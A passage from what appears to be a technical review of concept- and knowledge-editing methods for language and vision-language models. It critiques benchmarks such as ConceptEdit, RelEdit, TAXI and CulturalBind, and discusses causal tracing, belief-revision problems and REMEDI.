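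It is not clear why the method has this effect. In the original model tigers are felines, so pulling the edited layers back towards the original should make the model more likely to say so, which would lower the score. Zhang and colleagues write that they want to preserve the original link between "tiger" and "feline", and also that the tiger should not belong to the redefined concept. Both are possible only if the model distinguishes the two senses of "feline", but the questions use the same word for both. The extra round of training may simply have disturbed some membership answers. It would help to test whether the dropped instances are the ones that the new definition excludes, but in this data the new definition excludes nearly all instances.

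### Teaching a model what a picture shows

The edits in TAXI and ConceptEdit are false, which makes it hard to say what a model should answer about everything else. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, by Malvina Nikandrou and colleagues, uses true edits. Vision-language models take images as well as text, and they often fail to recognise things from cultures that are underrepresented in their training data. An edit teaches the model that a photograph shows, for example, a nadaswaram, a wind instrument, and so moves the thing in the picture out of the category the model wrongly gave it. Nikandrou and colleagues point out that if they had relabelled pictures of the nadaswaram as "oboe", nobody could say what the right answer for a real oboe was.

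The CulturalBind benchmark has 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts from 14 regions. Nearly 40% of the concepts are food or drink. The benchmark includes concepts with many real examples and excludes unique things such as a particular railway station. GPT-5.2 used the concepts' Wikipedia pages to write 5,321 questions about appearance and 5,298 about facts that no photograph shows.

Before any editing, the models could often describe a concept that they could not recognise. Gemma 3 27B correctly described 82.8% of the concepts from their names alone but recognised only 43.1% from images. Model size improved description much more than recognition. Between the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, correct descriptions rose from 56.2% to 77.4%, while recognition rose from 34.6% to 36.3%. The models were more likely to recognise concepts they could describe, but the correlation was weak in all of them.

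The editing experiments use only concepts that a model failed to recognise, 796 to 871 test cases for each of three models. After each edit, Nikandrou and colleagues test whether the model:

- names the concept in the same image (reliability) and in a different image of it;
- answers unrelated questions about other images as before;
- can describe the concept's appearance when the question gives its name but no image, such as what a nadaswaram is made of (text portability);
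- can answer a factual question about the thing in the edited image, such as "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" (image portability).

The last two use the word "portability" in yet another sense, for transfer between images and text. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, in percent:

| Editor | Reliability | Different image | Unrelated images | Text portability | Image portability |
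|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, image connector | 98.7 | 22.6 | 78.2 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last text layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 70.1 | 83.9 | 19.1 | 15.4 |
| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 | 29.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
| WISE, text routing | 100.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 17.3 | 14.2 |
| WISE, image routing | 86.6 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 19.3 | 15.2 |

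The connector is the part that passes image information to the language model. DPO trains the model to prefer the right name to its earlier wrong one. IKE, a form of in-context editing, adds 32 retrieved examples to the prompt. GRACE stores each edit separately and applies it only when the model's internal state closely matches the state stored with that edit. WISE keeps an edited copy of a weight matrix and chooses between the copy and the original for each input.

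Every editing method gets the model to name the edited image correctly, but some fail on other images of the same concept. GRACE scores 100 on the edited image and 6.4 on another image of the concept. IKE carries the name over to almost every new image of the concept but changes about 70% of the answers about unrelated images. MEND best balances generalizing to new images with preserving unrelated answers. None of the tests uses the images that would be hardest to tell apart, such as a similar instrument from a neighbouring tradition. The unrelated images come from a general collection, so a model that called every wind instrument a nadaswaram might not lose many points.

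Portability is low, between 7% and 28% across the three models. Text portability questions have no image, so they do not pass through the connector, and fine-tuning the connector cannot affect them. The 21.3 that connector fine-tuning scores on one model must therefore be the unedited model's score, and no other editor beats it. The baselines for the other two models, found the same way, are 15.7 and 22.0, and only IKE beats either, scoring 15.8 against 15.7. Models that learned to recognise a nadaswaram in a picture did not learn to describe one, and most edits made their descriptions slightly worse.

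Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a random sample of answers before and after editing:

| Model | Portability | Corrected | Damaged | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Text | 48 | 61 | 367 |
| | Image | 23 | 29 | 396 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text | 47 | 28 | 398 |
| | Image | 35 | 21 | 366 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text | 43 | 34 | 393 |
| | Image | 40 | 25 | 370 |

The rows add up to 236 corrected answers, 198 damaged ones and 2,290 unchanged ones. The paper concludes that edits link an image to a name without connecting it to what else the model has learned about the concept.

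Missing knowledge may explain some of the low image portability, because a model can transfer only the facts it has. Qwen3-VL 8B answers 39.3% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly when they name the concept and show no image. The figure is probably much lower for the edited concepts, which the model cannot recognise. Its score on questions about appearance is 46.7% over the whole benchmark and 21.3% for the edited concepts, though differences in scoring could explain some of that gap. The study gives no separate score for factual questions that name the edited concepts, so it is unclear how much of the low image portability comes from failed transfer and how much from missing knowledge.

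Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that this part may fail because the model identifies the thing in an image too late, in deeper layers than those that recall facts about it. Fine-tuning the connector, which comes before all the text layers, does improve image portability by 2 to 5 points over fine-tuning the last text layer.

When they applied the edits one after another without resetting the model, all the methods had deteriorated sharply by 50 edits. To find out why, they compared the final Qwen3-VL 4B model's reliability on the earliest and latest quarters of the edits. After fine-tuning the last text layer, the model named 19.2% of the early concepts and 54.4% of the late ones, which is ordinary forgetting. WISE with text routing scored 29.6% and 24.8%, so it was no better at recent edits than at old ones, and the edits were probably interfering with each other. The fine-tuning figures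 are hard to reconcile with their other finding that the same method falls to nearly zero after 250 edits on this model, unless the comparison used a model with fewer edits.

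## What the scores can and cannot show

Most of the evidence that edited models still classify instances by the old definition comes from yes-or-no questions about single instances. A model can do well on such questions by favoring one answer, without using the new definition. Under RelEdit's scoring, a model that answered "no" to everything would get 100 on Instance Change, and one that answered "yes" to everything would get 100 on Portability.

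### Combining the two scores

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other removes the effect of the habit. The useful quantity is the share of new instances that the model accepts minus the share of old instances that it accepts. In RelEdit, Instance Change is the share of old instances that the model rejects, so

$$\text{combined score} = \text{Portability} - (100 - \text{Instance Change}) = \text{Portability} + \text{Instance Change} - 100$$

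A model scores +100 if it sorts instances perfectly by the new definition and −100 if it sorts them perfectly by the old one. A model whose answers don't depend on the instance scores 0. For example, a model that answers yes 70% of the time for every instance scores 70 + 30 − 100 = 0.

Niu and colleagues do not report a combined score. The figures below are a new calculation from their published results for intra edits:

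| Editor | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.4 | −12.6 | −73.0 | −49.3 |
| MEND | −1.5 | −38.5 | −74.1 | −43.1 |
| ROME | −1.5 | −9.7 | −39.8 | −11.1 |
| MEMIT | −2.7 | −50.4 | −40.3 | −18.4 |
| In-context | −0.7 | −4.0 | −54.6 | −5.3 |
| MICE | +15.2 | +15.1 | −36.1 | +1.8 |

A negative score means the edited model is more likely to accept an old instance than a new one. Only three of the 24 scores are positive, all for MICE. Even ROME on LLaMA-2, which has the highest Instance Change of the 24, scores −40. So the main finding, that edited models mostly sort instances by the old definition, holds for LLaMA-2.

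A score near zero is harder to interpret because it can arise in different ways. After a MEND edit, GPT2-XL accepts 99.8% of the old instances and 98.2% of the new ones, which suggests that it accepts nearly any instance. In-context editing on Mistral gives similar rates, 99.6% and 94.3%. If an edit fully worked for half of the definitions and had no effect on the other half, the score would also be zero, but both acceptance rates would be about 50%.

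If each concept contributes one question to each score, the share of concepts for which a model answered both questions correctly cannot exceed the smaller of the two scores. That limit is 19% for ROME on LLaMA-2 and 0.44%, or two concepts out of 452, for in-context editing on Mistral. The highest limit in the main results is 33%, for ROME on GPT-J.

The combined score also weakens Niu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models tend to do better on the instance tests. Under in-context editing, Baichuan2's score drops from −22 for the 7B version to −35 for the 13B version, because the loss in Portability outweighs the gain in Instance Change. Qwen2's score drops from −3 at 0.5B to −30 at 7B, and from −15 to −32 with ROME. Only LLaMA-2 improves, from −55 to −50. The larger models may have learned more accurately which instances belong to which concepts, and so apply the old definition more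 consistently.

### Questions where the answer is usually yes

Of RelEdit's five tests, only Instance Change has "no" as the right answer. The right answer is "yes" for Portability, Alignment Belong and Alignment Compare. Instance Locality counts an answer as right if the edit leaves it unchanged. Its published examples are whether Salyut 6 is a space station and whether Field Combat is a video game, and an unedited model should say yes to both. A model that always said yes would therefore score close to 100 on four of the five tests.

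This weakens Niu and colleagues' case for in-context methods, which they say clearly beat the other editors on Portability, Instance Locality and Alignment Belong. In-context editing on Mistral scores 94, 95 and 89 on those three metrics, but 0.4 on Instance Change. A strong tendency to answer yes would produce roughly these scores, whereas a model that was using the new definition should not score so low on Instance Change.

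A control question would help to distinguish a model that applies the new definition from one that always says yes. After the edit that makes "island" mean an American football player, one could ask whether the space station Salyut 6 is an island. The answer is no both before and after the edit, so a model that always said yes would get it wrong. TAXI avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which cannot be answered with "yes".

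The prompt may also push models towards the old meanings. Wang and colleagues put two solved examples before each membership question, and the first uses "publisher", one of the benchmark's 452 concepts. After an edit redefines "publisher" as a very tall building, the prompt still classifies an Italian publishing house as a publisher, and then asks about Victoria University Press. The direct effect is at most one concept in 452, or 0.22 points. The indirect effect could be larger, because both examples rely on the ordinary meanings of words and come before every question.

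For in-context editing, the order of the prompt also matters. The two examples, whose answers are based on ordinary meanings, come between the new definition and the question meant to test it. RelEdit's membership questions have the same wording as ConceptEdit's, and several of its scores match exactly, so it probably uses the same examples.

The number of questions per concept is also uncertain. The pattern of scores suggests there is only one, as does RelEdit's worked example, which has one question per test although it lists three old instances of "island". But neither benchmark's definition of its scores gives the number. If there is only one, a score cannot show whether a model moved all of a concept's members or only the one in the question.

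### What the model answered before the edit

Both versions of Instance Change lose information. ConceptEdit's version is the difference between the answers before and after the edit, so a score of 10 could mean that 10% of the instances switched from yes to no, or that 30% did and 20% switched the other way. RelEdit's version does not use the answers from before the edit.

If GPT-J rejected 84 of the old instances before any edit, as the comparison with ConceptEdit suggests, it accepted the other 81.4%. Nobody has published how many new instances it accepted, so its combined score before editing could have been anywhere from −81 (none accepted) to +19 (all accepted). ROME's −9.7 on GPT-J could therefore be anything from a 72-point improvement to a 28-point decline. MICE's +15.1 on the same model is uncertain in the same way. Its +15.2 on GPT2-XL is more convincing as an improvement, since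 that model seems to have accepted almost every old instance before editing.

For Mistral, fine-tuning barely changed the model, so the fine-tuned version can again stand in for the unedited one. It scores −49.3, so ROME gains about 38 points and in-context editing about 44. Nearly all of the gain from in-context editing comes from accepting more new instances (51% to 94%), not from rejecting old ones. That could be a step towards the new definition or just a stronger tendency to answer yes.

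A single row for the unedited model, like the one that Powell and colleagues include for TAXI, would settle most of this.

### Three readings of an edit

The scores also depend on a prior question, which is what the model ought to answer. The sentence "The definition of publisher is very tall building" can mean at least three things:

- The word has a new use. From now on people call skyscrapers "publishers", and nothing else in the world has changed.
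- The boundary of the category has moved. The category is still the same one, but it has a new test for membership, as when astronomers redefined "planet".
- The sentence is a false belief about publishers themselves. The companies that people call publishers turn out to be very tall buildings.

These readings give different answers:

| Reading | Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | Is the Empire State Building a publisher? | Is Victoria University Press a very tall building? |
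|---|---|---|---|
| New use for the word | no | yes | no |
| Moved boundary | no | yes | no |
| False belief | yes | unclear | yes |

ConceptEdit and RelEdit score answers according to the first two rows of the table. A model that treats the edit as a belief about publishers should keep Victoria University Press in the category, but Instance Change will count that as a failure. It would then be consistent for the model to recite the new definition and keep the old members. There is no evidence that the models reason this way. The third question in the table would test it, but neither benchmark asks that question. RelEdit's superclass question, "Does island belong to the superclass species?", does not test it because the answer is yes on all three readings.

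TAXI requires the false-belief reading. When an edit makes a Labrador a kind of cow, the model is supposed to treat the Labrador as the same subject, now with the properties of cows, and not to conclude that "Labrador" names an existing breed of cattle. TAXI therefore requires a different interpretation of similar-looking sentences than the definition benchmarks do.

The difference between a new use and a moved boundary disappears when the two definitions have nothing in common, as in the table, but it matters for realistic changes. The 2006 vote removed one planet out of nine, so the correct Instance Change for "planet" is about 11. A score of 100 would mean the model had removed all nine, including Earth.

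The scores are also harder to interpret because a word often gains a new meaning without losing its old one, as when "mouse" came to mean a computer device as well as an animal. If an edit added a meaning in this way, the model would classify both Victoria University Press and the Empire State Building as publishers, scoring 0 on Instance Change and 100 on Portability. In-context editing on Mistral comes close to these scores. Niu and colleagues left out words that already have more than one meaning, reasoning that existing editors overwrite the original meaning and so cannot handle them. But their own results show that editors often fail to overwrite it, so an edit could give a second meaning to a word that had only one. The control question about Salyut 6 would help here too, since a model that had added a meaning to "island" should still answer that a space station is not an island.

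### The belief-revision critique

Deciding what should change after an edit is also hard for edits that don't involve concepts. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have taken over an old problem from philosophy, belief revision, without noticing how much of it is unsolved. Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The paper lists twelve open problems, and several apply directly to definition edits.

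A new fact often leaves several possible worlds open. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but people often cannot agree on which world that is. Definition edits raise the same difficulty. If islands are football players, then either Saba Island is not an island or Saba Island plays football, and the edit does not determine which.

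A second problem is that an editor typically receives only an input and output, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. People rely on these to work out what a claim means and whether to believe it. The astronomers' resolution on planets came with an authority, a date and an explicit list of conditions, and it was clear that they were changing a classification, not reporting a discovery. The line "The definition of island is athlete who plays American football" has none of this context. Hase and colleagues add that developers sometimes want a model to reject false claims from untrustworthy users, so a model that resists an edit is not always wrong.

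A third problem concerns background beliefs, which they explain with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If the apple is the last one, it settles the question, but if billions are left, it is almost no evidence. Two rational people with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Similarly, a model's odd answer after an edit could be a failure to update or a sensible consequence of its other beliefs.

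Hase and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had taken a model's background beliefs into account when judging an edit. That is slightly too strong for concept editing, since ConceptEdit and RelEdit both filter instances by the unedited model's answers. But these filters check only one belief per instance, and they do not always work, as the GPT-J results show.

The fourth problem is how to label answers that are matters of degree. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Membership in a vaguely defined category is often a matter of degree too. RelEdit marks every answer 1 or 0, and Niu and colleagues defend their scores as objective for that reason. Binary marking does make the scoring objective, but deciding which answer is right can still require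 judgment.

Instance Change also misses partial changes. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express uncertainty through the probability it gives to an answer or through what the answer says, such as "I am 80% sure". If an edit lowered a model's probability of "yes" from 99% to 55%, the model would still answer yes, and Instance Change would record no effect.

### Do language models have beliefs to edit?

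Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs in the relevant sense. Some researchers see a model as a simulator of the many authors in its training text, so that beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating. It is then unclear whose belief an edit changes, and the edit might take effect only in some contexts. Other researchers see a model as a database, which should not be expected to keep its own contents consistent, so its developers are responsible for doing so. Training a model to answer truthfully, as is common for chatbots, may give it something more like beliefs of its own, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far this goes.

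Even if a model has beliefs, it may not have a way to revise them that an editor can use. Models learn to predict the next token from a fixed collection of text, and later training usually relies on a fixed set of human judgements. Neither process requires a model to take in new information over time and adjust its other beliefs to fit. Hase and colleagues therefore see no reason why a few steps of training on one sentence should make a model revise its beliefs rationally. They do mention, as evidence on the other side, that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

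An edit may fail to spread for at least three reasons. The editor may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be reproducing its training text without trying to be consistent. Any of these could explain ROME's −40 on LLaMA-2.

Their own remedy is to use an artificial setting where the right answers are known. They generated sentences about Wikidata entities and chose how the properties depend on each other, so that, for example, a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the standard rules, to the same data. After each edit, they compared the language model's probabilities with the exact ones. The edits spread poorly to related facts, and the language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian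 ones. This supports the general finding about edits with a much firmer standard of correctness, though in a far simpler setting and for facts instead of definitions.

### The case for artificial edits

Powell and colleagues agree that many tests with made-up facts leave it unclear what else should change. They argue that false edits to category membership avoid this problem because everyone knows what follows from being a dog. Their human study supports this argument by showing that people given the same instructions mostly pick the same possible world, although other worlds remain possible.

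Definition edits lack this kind of support. Niu and colleagues had three volunteers check 300 examples each, with agreement rates of 94% to 96%, but the volunteers judged only whether the original definition fitted the concept's name. Wang and colleagues used a human judge only to check GPT-4's grading. Neither paper reports how people answer the membership questions after reading "The definition of island is athlete who plays American football". A small, cheap study would show whether people interpret the new definitions in the way the benchmarks' scoring requires.

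Wang and colleagues describe their edits as "concept distortion" and use them partly to study how models store concepts, for which a large, artificial change may be more informative than a subtle one. Hase and colleagues also accept absurd edits as stress tests, since people who want to be able to correct any belief a model has need to check that editing methods work on the most deeply held ones. But the right answers are least clear in these cases. For example, if the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

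The case is weaker for RelEdit's claim that its intra and inter edits simulate minor and significant changes in real concepts. Its inter edits redefine "noble" as a baseball team, "cyclist" as a set of television episodes and "continent" as a player of traditional Irish sports. The intra edits also replace whole definitions, and real concepts seldom change that way. The paper's ethics statement says that researchers should edit models with correct knowledge, which none of its test edits do.

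Testing editors on false edits may also overstate how well they would work in practice. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inserting a falsehood into a model is easier than correcting a mistake. They suggest testing with facts that became true after a model's training cutoff. For concepts, this would give realistic edits with known consequences, but official redefinitions are rare, so the test set would probably be small.

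### Old and small models

The age and size of the models tested also limit the conclusions. GPT2-XL was released in 2019, GPT-J in 2021, and LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B in 2023, and the largest of these four has 7 billion weights. The newest models in RelEdit are the Qwen2 family from 2024, in sizes up to 7B, and its largest are the 13B versions of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2. Powell and colleagues used only Llama-2 7B. The 2026 study of MOSE covered newer models but has no membership scores.

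Wang and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both say that a shortage of computing power limited their experiments. ROME, MEMIT and other weight editors also need access to a model's weights, which companies do not release for many of their strongest models. Outsiders can test those models only with in-context methods such as MICE.

The type of model may matter as much as its size. GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the version of Mistral in these tests had no training in following instructions, so they treat a new definition in the prompt as text to continue rather than as an instruction to follow. A current chatbot that reasons in writing before it answers could plausibly do far better on the same questions. The weight-editing results are harder to extrapolate. ROME's combined score on Qwen2 got worse as the model grew from 0.5B to 7B, but a trend across three small models is weak evidence about one with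 hundreds of billions of weights.

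## Evidence from inside the model

When an edited model gives a wrong answer about Victoria University Press, the edit may have failed to attach the new definition to the word "publisher", or it may have succeeded and the model answered from an older association anyway. The answer alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have examined the hidden states that a model computes before it answers, and in some experiments have changed those states directly.

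### Causal tracing

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, the method behind ROME's choice of where to edit, to look for definitions and category memberships in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The method compares three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The clean run has no noise. In the corrupted run, noise on the subject's name lowers the probability of the right answer to $P_*$. The restored run keeps the noise but puts back the clean hidden state $h_i^l$ of one token $i$ at one layer $l$, and the probability becomes $P_*^{\text{clean } h_i^l}$. Wang and colleagues set the noise level at three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors.

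The indirect effect of the state is the probability that it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_*^{\text{clean } h_i^l} - P_*$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499, a little over half of the drop caused by the noise.

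Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map. Restoring only the feed-forward output or only the attention output shows which of the two matters. These maps tend to have an "early site" at the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and a "late site" at the prompt's last token in the later layers. The late site is less informative because the model makes its prediction at the last token, so a state near the end of that computation already contains most of the answer.

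### Tracing "publisher"

Wang and colleagues traced the concept "publisher" with three prompts and averaged the results over its instances. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers. They found strong effects in these places:

| Prompt | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| "[instance] is a type of" | early site | late site |
| "The definition of [concept] is" | early site, and the last few layers of the late site | early site, and the middle layers of the late site |
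| "Whether [instance] is a type of [concept]" | no layers singled out | first ten layers |

In the third prompt, the last token still had the most influence on the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention in the early layers is central to the link between an instance and its concept. They suggest this could explain why locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, which modify feed-forward weights, can change a definition without changing the instances.

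The evidence is limited because the maps cover two of the benchmark's 452 concepts. The second, "school", is in the appendix and shows a similar pattern.

The prompts also differ in form. One calls for a category, one for a long phrase and one for a yes or a no. Attention moves information between tokens, so it should matter more when the answer depends on two names than on one. The shift to early attention in the third prompt may therefore reflect the form of the question. Tracing "Whether Paris is the capital of France" alongside "The capital of France is" would show whether the same shift appears for facts unrelated to categories.

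The biggest problem with this explanation is that it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' editing results on the same model. ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the answers about instances, far more than the other editors did. Fine-tuning, which doesn't first locate where the knowledge is stored, produced the new definition most often and changed almost no answers about instances. If separate storage protected the instances from locate-and-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT should not have had the largest effect on them.

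### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

The argument also assumes that the best place to edit something is the place where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption for facts, a year before the belief-revision critique by the same first author. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they traced the feed-forward layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

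$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}$$

If the assumption held, edits would work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for ROME on GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was about zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

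These figures overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at the last layer.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other editing tasks, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. The tasks included erasing a fact, strengthening one, and forcing the right answer from a noisy input, which is very close to what tracing does. The tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variance. The main result also held on another dataset (zsRE), on GPT2-XL and with a different localization method.

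They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information is during a computation, not where a change would have the most effect. They still credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where ROME edits work best.

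The experiments cover short factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion weights. The scores measure the new answer, rewordings of it and unrelated subjects, but not the new answer's consequences. The study therefore undermines the inference that an edit has to go where attention matters, but it doesn't show where an edit would have to go to change memberships. One way to find out would be to edit the definition of "publisher" at each layer in turn and measure Instance Change each time, which neither paper does.

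### The role of the key

Another explanation doesn't require definitions and memberships to be stored separately. It is inferred from how ROME works and is not a published finding. ROME computes its key at the last token of the edited subject's name, and the new value affects another token only as far as that token's key resembles the edited one.

In a TAXI edit, the subject is the thing whose category changes, such as "Labrador". Every forward question contains that name, as in "A sound a Labrador makes is", so the new value enters the computation each time. In a ConceptEdit edit, the subject is the concept being redefined, such as "publisher". The key at the end of "Victoria University Press" differs from the key for "publisher", so the edited layer returns nearly what it returned before, which probably includes the fact that the press is a publisher.

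The membership question does contain the edited word, but it comes late. Take the edit that gives "military person" the definition of a jockey, and the question "Whether Earle Wheeler belongs to category military person?" The model processes text from left to right, so its states for "Earle Wheeler" cannot depend on the edited word that follows. They probably still encode that he was a general. At "military person" the edited layer then adds something about riding in horse races. (For "publisher" the order is less clear-cut, because one of the solved examples before the question already contains the word.)

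The model could now answer in two ways. It could compare what it recalls about Wheeler with the new definition, and answer no. Or it could match the category it already associates with Wheeler to the category named in the question, and answer yes. The second way needs no definition, and a model would get plenty of practice at it from text about generals.

Similarly, MEND's update barely changes a layer's output unless the layer's input resembles a vector derived from the edit's prompt. Fine-tuning on one example also builds its update from the inputs in that example.

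Two earlier results fit this explanation. ROME's property consistency in TAXI falls from .43 on forward questions to .10 on reversed ones, where the subject's name comes too late to act as a key. Portability also rose when Niu and colleagues added edits about individual football players to the edit that redefines "island", as we would expect if each player's name has its own key.

The key doesn't explain some other results. The same batch of edits also raised Instance Change, although the batch included no old instances. ROME moves a third of the instances on LLaMA-2 but only a tenth on Mistral. The most serious difficulty is in-context editing, which has no key. The definition is in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it, yet the models still keep nearly all the old members. The key can explain why a weight edit doesn't change a model's associations with an instance's name,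 but something else must make those associations override a definition in the prompt.

A direct test would compare questions with and without the concept's name. If the explanation is right, an edit to "publisher" should not change the answer to "What kind of organisation is Victoria University Press?" A second edit, with the press itself as the subject, should change that answer.

### How models represent category membership

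Rodriguez and colleagues looked for where an unedited model determines that one category includes another. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The made-up word prevents the model from relying on what it learned about robins' real properties.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, which resembles causal tracing but swaps information between two questions instead of adding noise. Suppose one question asks whether a robin is a bird (yes) and the other asks whether an orchid is a bird (no). The researchers copy part of a hidden state from the first question into the second. If that part encodes "this is a kind of that", the second answer should change to yes. Because the information may be spread across many numbers, a training step learns how to rotate the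 state to find the right part. To check that the training wasn't creating the effect, they repeated the search with "yes" and "no" replaced by the arbitrary words "chart" and "view", and it succeeded less often.

Swaps at the name of the broader category had little effect. They worked best around the last token of the second name ("robins"), at layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the largest Gemma model. The second name is the first point at which the model has processed both names, so it is a natural place to compare them. The result therefore doesn't mean that models store membership with the narrower category.

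ConceptEdit's question names the instance before the concept. If models compare the two names in the same way there, the comparison takes place at the concept's name, where a ROME edit acts. The edited value would then be available at the right point, yet the model would still mostly answer from the old category. That would favor the second of the two routes above, in which the model matches category names and ignores the definition.

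Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the part of the state that encodes membership encodes similarity too. They trained the swap on a balanced mix of examples, then tested it on the hardest ones: members that are unlike their category and non-members that resemble it, as bees resemble birds. The share of swaps with the expected result fell from 80–85% to 63–67% when similarity was measured using human judgements about objects, but by only 3 to 5 points when it was measured using how words are used in text. They name TAXI and ConceptEdit among the work that assumes properties simply follow category membership, and their results cast doubt on that assumption. They suggest measuring how edits affect this part of the state, but did not do this. It would be a good test of the explanations in this section.

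*Latent Taxonomies* shows how such a structure can arise. The researchers trained models on text about made-up entities that belong to a tree of categories the text never names. After training, clustering the entities by the similarity of their hidden states in a middle layer reproduced the tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and came close for the smaller Pythia 160M. Neither model showed the tree before training. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, a new property no longer spread more readily within a category than between categories.

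In that setting, a category is the similarity produced by many shared properties. The study contrasts its made-up words with research on natural concepts, including Nava and Wyart (2026), who argue that hierarchies in hidden states come from which words occur together. If real categories work similarly, redefining "publisher" in one sentence leaves the hidden states of hundreds of presses as close together as before, and the model probably still associates the word "publisher" with them.

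### REMEDI

A researcher can also change a concept's hidden state directly. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced a method called REMEDI that does this for named people and places and for ordinary nouns. The model's weights stay the same, and the edit lasts for a single run. To make an olive metallic, REMEDI replaces the state at the word "olive" with

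$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

where $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the state that the model computed for "olive" and $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the model's average state over the words "is made of metal". The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned, and this $W$ has nothing to do with the feed-forward matrix that ROME edits. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a high probability to text that should follow from the edit. A penalty discourages changes to its predictions on the words in between.

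For nouns, Hernandez and colleagues used the McRae norms, a collection of 2,526 typical features that people listed for 541 concepts, with 30 people describing each concept. The researchers used the norms to build a dataset of 10,000 entries, half for training and half for testing. Each entry has a concept, its original features, a new feature to add, and other features that tend to go with the new one, such as "is shiny" with "is made of metal".

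The experiment measured how much the edit changed the probability GPT-J gave each feature, and how well the model's probabilities correlated with figures from the human data. The baseline was a sentence in the prompt, such as "An olive is made of metal". The changes below are in percentage points.

| | Related features: change | Related features: correlation with people | Original features: change | Original features: correlation with people | Random features: change |
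|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | .11 | – | .26 | – |
| Sentence in the prompt | 0.4 | .16 | 0.0 | .25 | 0.0 |
| REMEDI | 7.1 | .29 | 0.5 | .19 | 0.2 |

REMEDI raised the probability of related features by 7.1 points, compared with 0.4 for putting the sentence in the prompt, and nearly tripled the correlation with human judgments. For example, after an edit that made an olive metal, the model gave a higher probability to the olive being shiny. These edits seem to spread to related features in a way that definition edits do not, but the comparison favors REMEDI because it was trained on pairs of related features, with one as the edit and the other as the text to make more probable. The test used different pairs but measured the same kind of inference, and the model with the sentence in its prompt had no such training.

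The human figures for related features are also approximate. To estimate how often a feature $f_2$ goes with a feature $f_1$, Hernandez and colleagues multiplied the share of people who listed $f_1$ for each concept by the share who listed $f_2$, added up these products, and divided the total by the number of concepts for which anyone listed $f_1$. Under their own assumptions, they should have divided by the sum of the shares for $f_1$, which is smaller unless everyone listed $f_1$ for each of those concepts. The estimates are therefore too low by a factor that varies with $f_1$, which may have distorted the correlations.

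For the original features, the match with people fell from .26 to .19. The average change in probability was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 3.6 points, so some features became more probable and others less. Part of the drop is correct, because a metal olive should be less edible than the ordinary olives people in the study were describing. The published averages combine features that conflict with the new one and features that should survive it, such as an olive's size, so they cannot show how much of the drop is damage.

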